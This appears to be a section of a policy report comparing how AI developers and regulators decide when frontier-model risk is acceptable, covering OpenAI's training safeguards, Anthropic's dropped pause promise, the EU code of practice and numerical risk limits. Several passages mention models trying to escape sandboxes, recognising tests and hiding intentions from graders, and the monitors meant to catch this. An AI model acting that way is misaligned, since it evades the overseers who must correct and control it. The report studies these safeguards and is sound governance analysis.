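The Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, so a decision about whether to release them could not have prevented it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents earlier, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be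 as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Many of OpenAI's guidelines follow the error-tolerance rule. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, but also strengthen the isolated environments in case it tries to escape, monitor it continuously, and have a system that automatically pauses the run and alerts a person. They should store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them. One guideline is closer to a threshold, since it asks developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and to stop work above a set level. OpenAI also recommends hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders, because a model that learns to please them might learn to hide its intentions.

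The guidelines cover training but not release, and they leave the developer to judge its own documents. They also describe what developers should do, which is weaker than a commitment. But by 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. The company had also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it tested the isolation for weaknesses by having its strongest models try to break out.

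According to the November post, if one layer of protection fails, others should prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. This is almost exactly how this report defines error tolerance. OpenAI drew this lesson from the Hugging Face attack and reports that the new requirements slow its releases. The Safety Advisory Group may review the company's judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This adds a check from outside management but within the organisation.

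OpenAI has proposed a stricter rule for fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human direction. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's view that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely". Read literally, this resembles the certainty rule, but how strict it is depends on what counts as safe and who decides. OpenAI adds that the decision should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. It says that such research isn't happening yet, so the rule has not required the company to give anything up so far.

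### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop training. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, sorted models into safety levels, with stricter protections for more capable models. The levels would require the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI outgrew its safety procedures, in a passage that PC Gamer quotes. Protections therefore scaled with the stakes, and the default was to stop training if those for the next level weren't ready.

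Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company cited increased competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has separate sections for its recommendations for the whole industry, its own safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with provisions for outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Whether Anthropic would pause now depends partly on how close its competitors are.

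The explanation has some merit, because a pause by one company may do little good if others carry on, and the old policy didn't account for this. But the revised policy lets a company that wants to continue justify doing so partly by its own judgment of its rivals. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would let rivals get ahead, so an exception for that situation removes much of the promise's value.

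Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. In its defence, Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework and had revised it several times before. By July the policy had reached *Version 3.4* (2026). Revision is necessary when knowledge changes this fast, and some revisions may have made the policy stricter. But a rule that a company can change whenever it likes can't bind the company to a decision it no longer wants to make.

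After dropping the promise, Anthropic still paused risky work in August 2026 and postponed its next model's main training in November. Both steps set the company back, and no rule clearly required them. The change mainly hurts outsiders, who could once compare Anthropic's protections with its published levels and object if it went ahead with protections that fell short. Now they also have to judge its position in the race, which the company knows far more about than they do.

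OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the adjustment and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI didn't cite this exception when it released Astra.

### The European code of practice

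The European Union has the most detailed public rule on accepting such risks, in its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and following the code is one way to show that they do.

Under the code, a company sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance. These are usually measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and they may include estimates of the risk itself. The company then judges each systemic risk against these criteria, and it may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must first reduce them, which may mean restricting the model or not releasing it.

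So the code applies the stakes-scaled rule but leaves the company to propose the threshold. It also adds two useful requirements. The first is a safety margin, to allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that people get around. If a company's danger tier starts at 60 points on some test, and its tests might underestimate a model by 10 points, it should act as though the tier starts at 50. Engineers design bridges with a similar margin, and one would have made a difference to a result as close as Astra's 0.528.

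The company must judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk. This makes it harder to exploit the loophole described earlier, in which a developer divides one unacceptable risk into three that each pass. However, the requirement applies to one model at a time. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out a related gap in Anthropic's original policy, because several models could each be below the threshold for catastrophe but exceed it when people use them together.

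The company makes the first judgement, but the European Commission's AI Office can examine it, and the Commission has legal powers to restrict or withdraw a model. The code could therefore be stronger than any company's own policy, but it is hard to find a release that it has changed. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how its practices meet the code and a California law on AI transparency, but the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. When OpenAI explained its decisions about Astra in August and September, it cited the Preparedness Framework and did not mention the code. The risk assessment in OpenAI's governance framework covers released models, and internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

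### Waiting for scientific consensus

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The decision to lift the prohibition would therefore not depend on the companies' own judgement.

This is a strong version of the precautionary principle, because it imposes a ban and puts the burden of proof on those who want to lift it. It differs slightly from the certainty rule, because scientists can broadly agree while some doubt remains, and they can be wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb agreed on a range for its yield that was far too low.

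Consensus also does not guarantee a low probability of disaster. Suppose that 95 of 100 experts put the risk at one in a million and five put it at 10%. Many people would call that a broad consensus, but the average estimate is about 0.5%. Now suppose that all 100 agree on 1%. Some might call the project safe, although the risk is twice as high as in the first case. The statement does not specify how much risk "safely" allows, so even a vote of every expert would not settle whether the risk is acceptable.

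The statement also does not name anyone to decide when the consensus exists. That is reasonable for a short public appeal, but a law would have to name someone. Whoever chose the experts would have great influence over the result. If lawmakers counted only people who build such systems, they would be relying on experts with a financial interest, but excluding those people might leave out essential knowledge.

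The condition of public support takes into account whether people accept the risk, which the three rules omit. People may refuse a risk of one in a million because nobody asked them or because the gains would go to others, and more safety research can't settle those objections.

The ban covers only superintelligence, so researchers could still learn from weaker systems, as Goertzel wanted. If those systems turn out to be too different from superintelligence for scientists to reach a consensus about it, a defender of Wildavsky might object that the ban stops anyone from building the system they would need to study. The ban would then last indefinitely, and whether that is a defect depends on how dangerous it is to wait.

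| Policy or decision | Closest rule | Who judges | Effect on decisions so far | Relaxed when costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating Astra as possibly Critical | Precautionary principle | OpenAI | Paused work and contributed to delays | No |
| Releasing Astra with restrictions | Stakes-scaled, supported by error tolerance | OpenAI's leadership | Limited access to hacking abilities | Not yet, though wider access is planned |
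| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | Stakes-scaled | OpenAI | Stopped a planned release | No |
| Anthropic's original promise to pause | Stakes-scaled | Anthropic | No pause known to have resulted | Yes, in February 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Stakes-scaled, with a safety margin | The developer, subject to official review | None apparent | Too early to tell |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Precautionary principle | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure | None | Never in force |

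Every rule that visibly changed a decision was one that a company applied to itself, partly because companies control their own releases and describe their decisions in their own terms. As a result, the best evidence that these rules work comes from the companies being judged.

### Would a number help?

None of these policies sets a maximum probability of disaster. In 2024, Anthropic researchers who sketched possible safety cases wrote that a safety case should ideally establish a bound on that probability, though a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that companies calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. He called this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, whose supposed threshold for the Trinity test was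 discussed earlier, and estimated it at about 90%.

A numerical limit is attractive because it applies directly to the risk people care about, unlike a list of capabilities. A company may treat a model as Critical and release it anyway because the safeguards are "sufficient", and nobody outside can tell whether it has accepted a risk of one in a million or one in a hundred. A single limit would also let regulators compare companies, and compare AI with aircraft or nuclear power stations.

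The usual objection is that the estimates are too unreliable. Suppose, using three invented figures, that 200 capable groups try to misuse a model over a year, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards and mounting a serious attack, and that 1 in 100 such attacks would be disastrous. The chance of disaster is then about 0.2%, twice the 0.1% limit. But if each figure could be ten times too high or too low, the chance could be anything from 1 in 500,000 to well over 80%.

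That exaggerates the uncertainty, since the three figures are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each figure has a 95% chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value, the combined range is about 0.004% to 10%. This range still includes the 0.1% limit, so a company that wants to release the model can defend an estimate below the limit while its critics defend one above it. A numerical limit may then make their disagreement look more precise than it is without resolving it.

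Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in 2024. Companies would use a limit on risk to decide which capabilities should trigger which safeguards, then base their decisions mostly on the capabilities, which are easier to test. They would not have to estimate the risk again for each release, but they would still rely on weak estimates to choose the capabilities and safeguards. If the estimates became more reliable, companies could use the limit more directly.

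Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for the numbers in Anthropic's original policy, which defined a catastrophe in terms of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even with better risk estimates, a company could get a model into a lower risk class by arguing for a higher death toll in the definition. She wanted international groups from several disciplines to justify and review the figures. Until evaluation methods improve, she would apply the precautionary principle to the higher safety levels, with larger margins, longer tests and staged release.

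A rough estimate can still be useful if companies publish it with its assumptions. In the example above, another independent safeguard that stopped nine in ten of the serious attacks would reduce the central estimate from 0.2% to 0.02%, and the range to about 0.0004% to 1%. The limit would still fall within the range, so the calculation could not settle whether to release the model. But the safeguard would cut every estimate in the range to about a tenth, which would give the company a good reason to add it before arguing about the limit.
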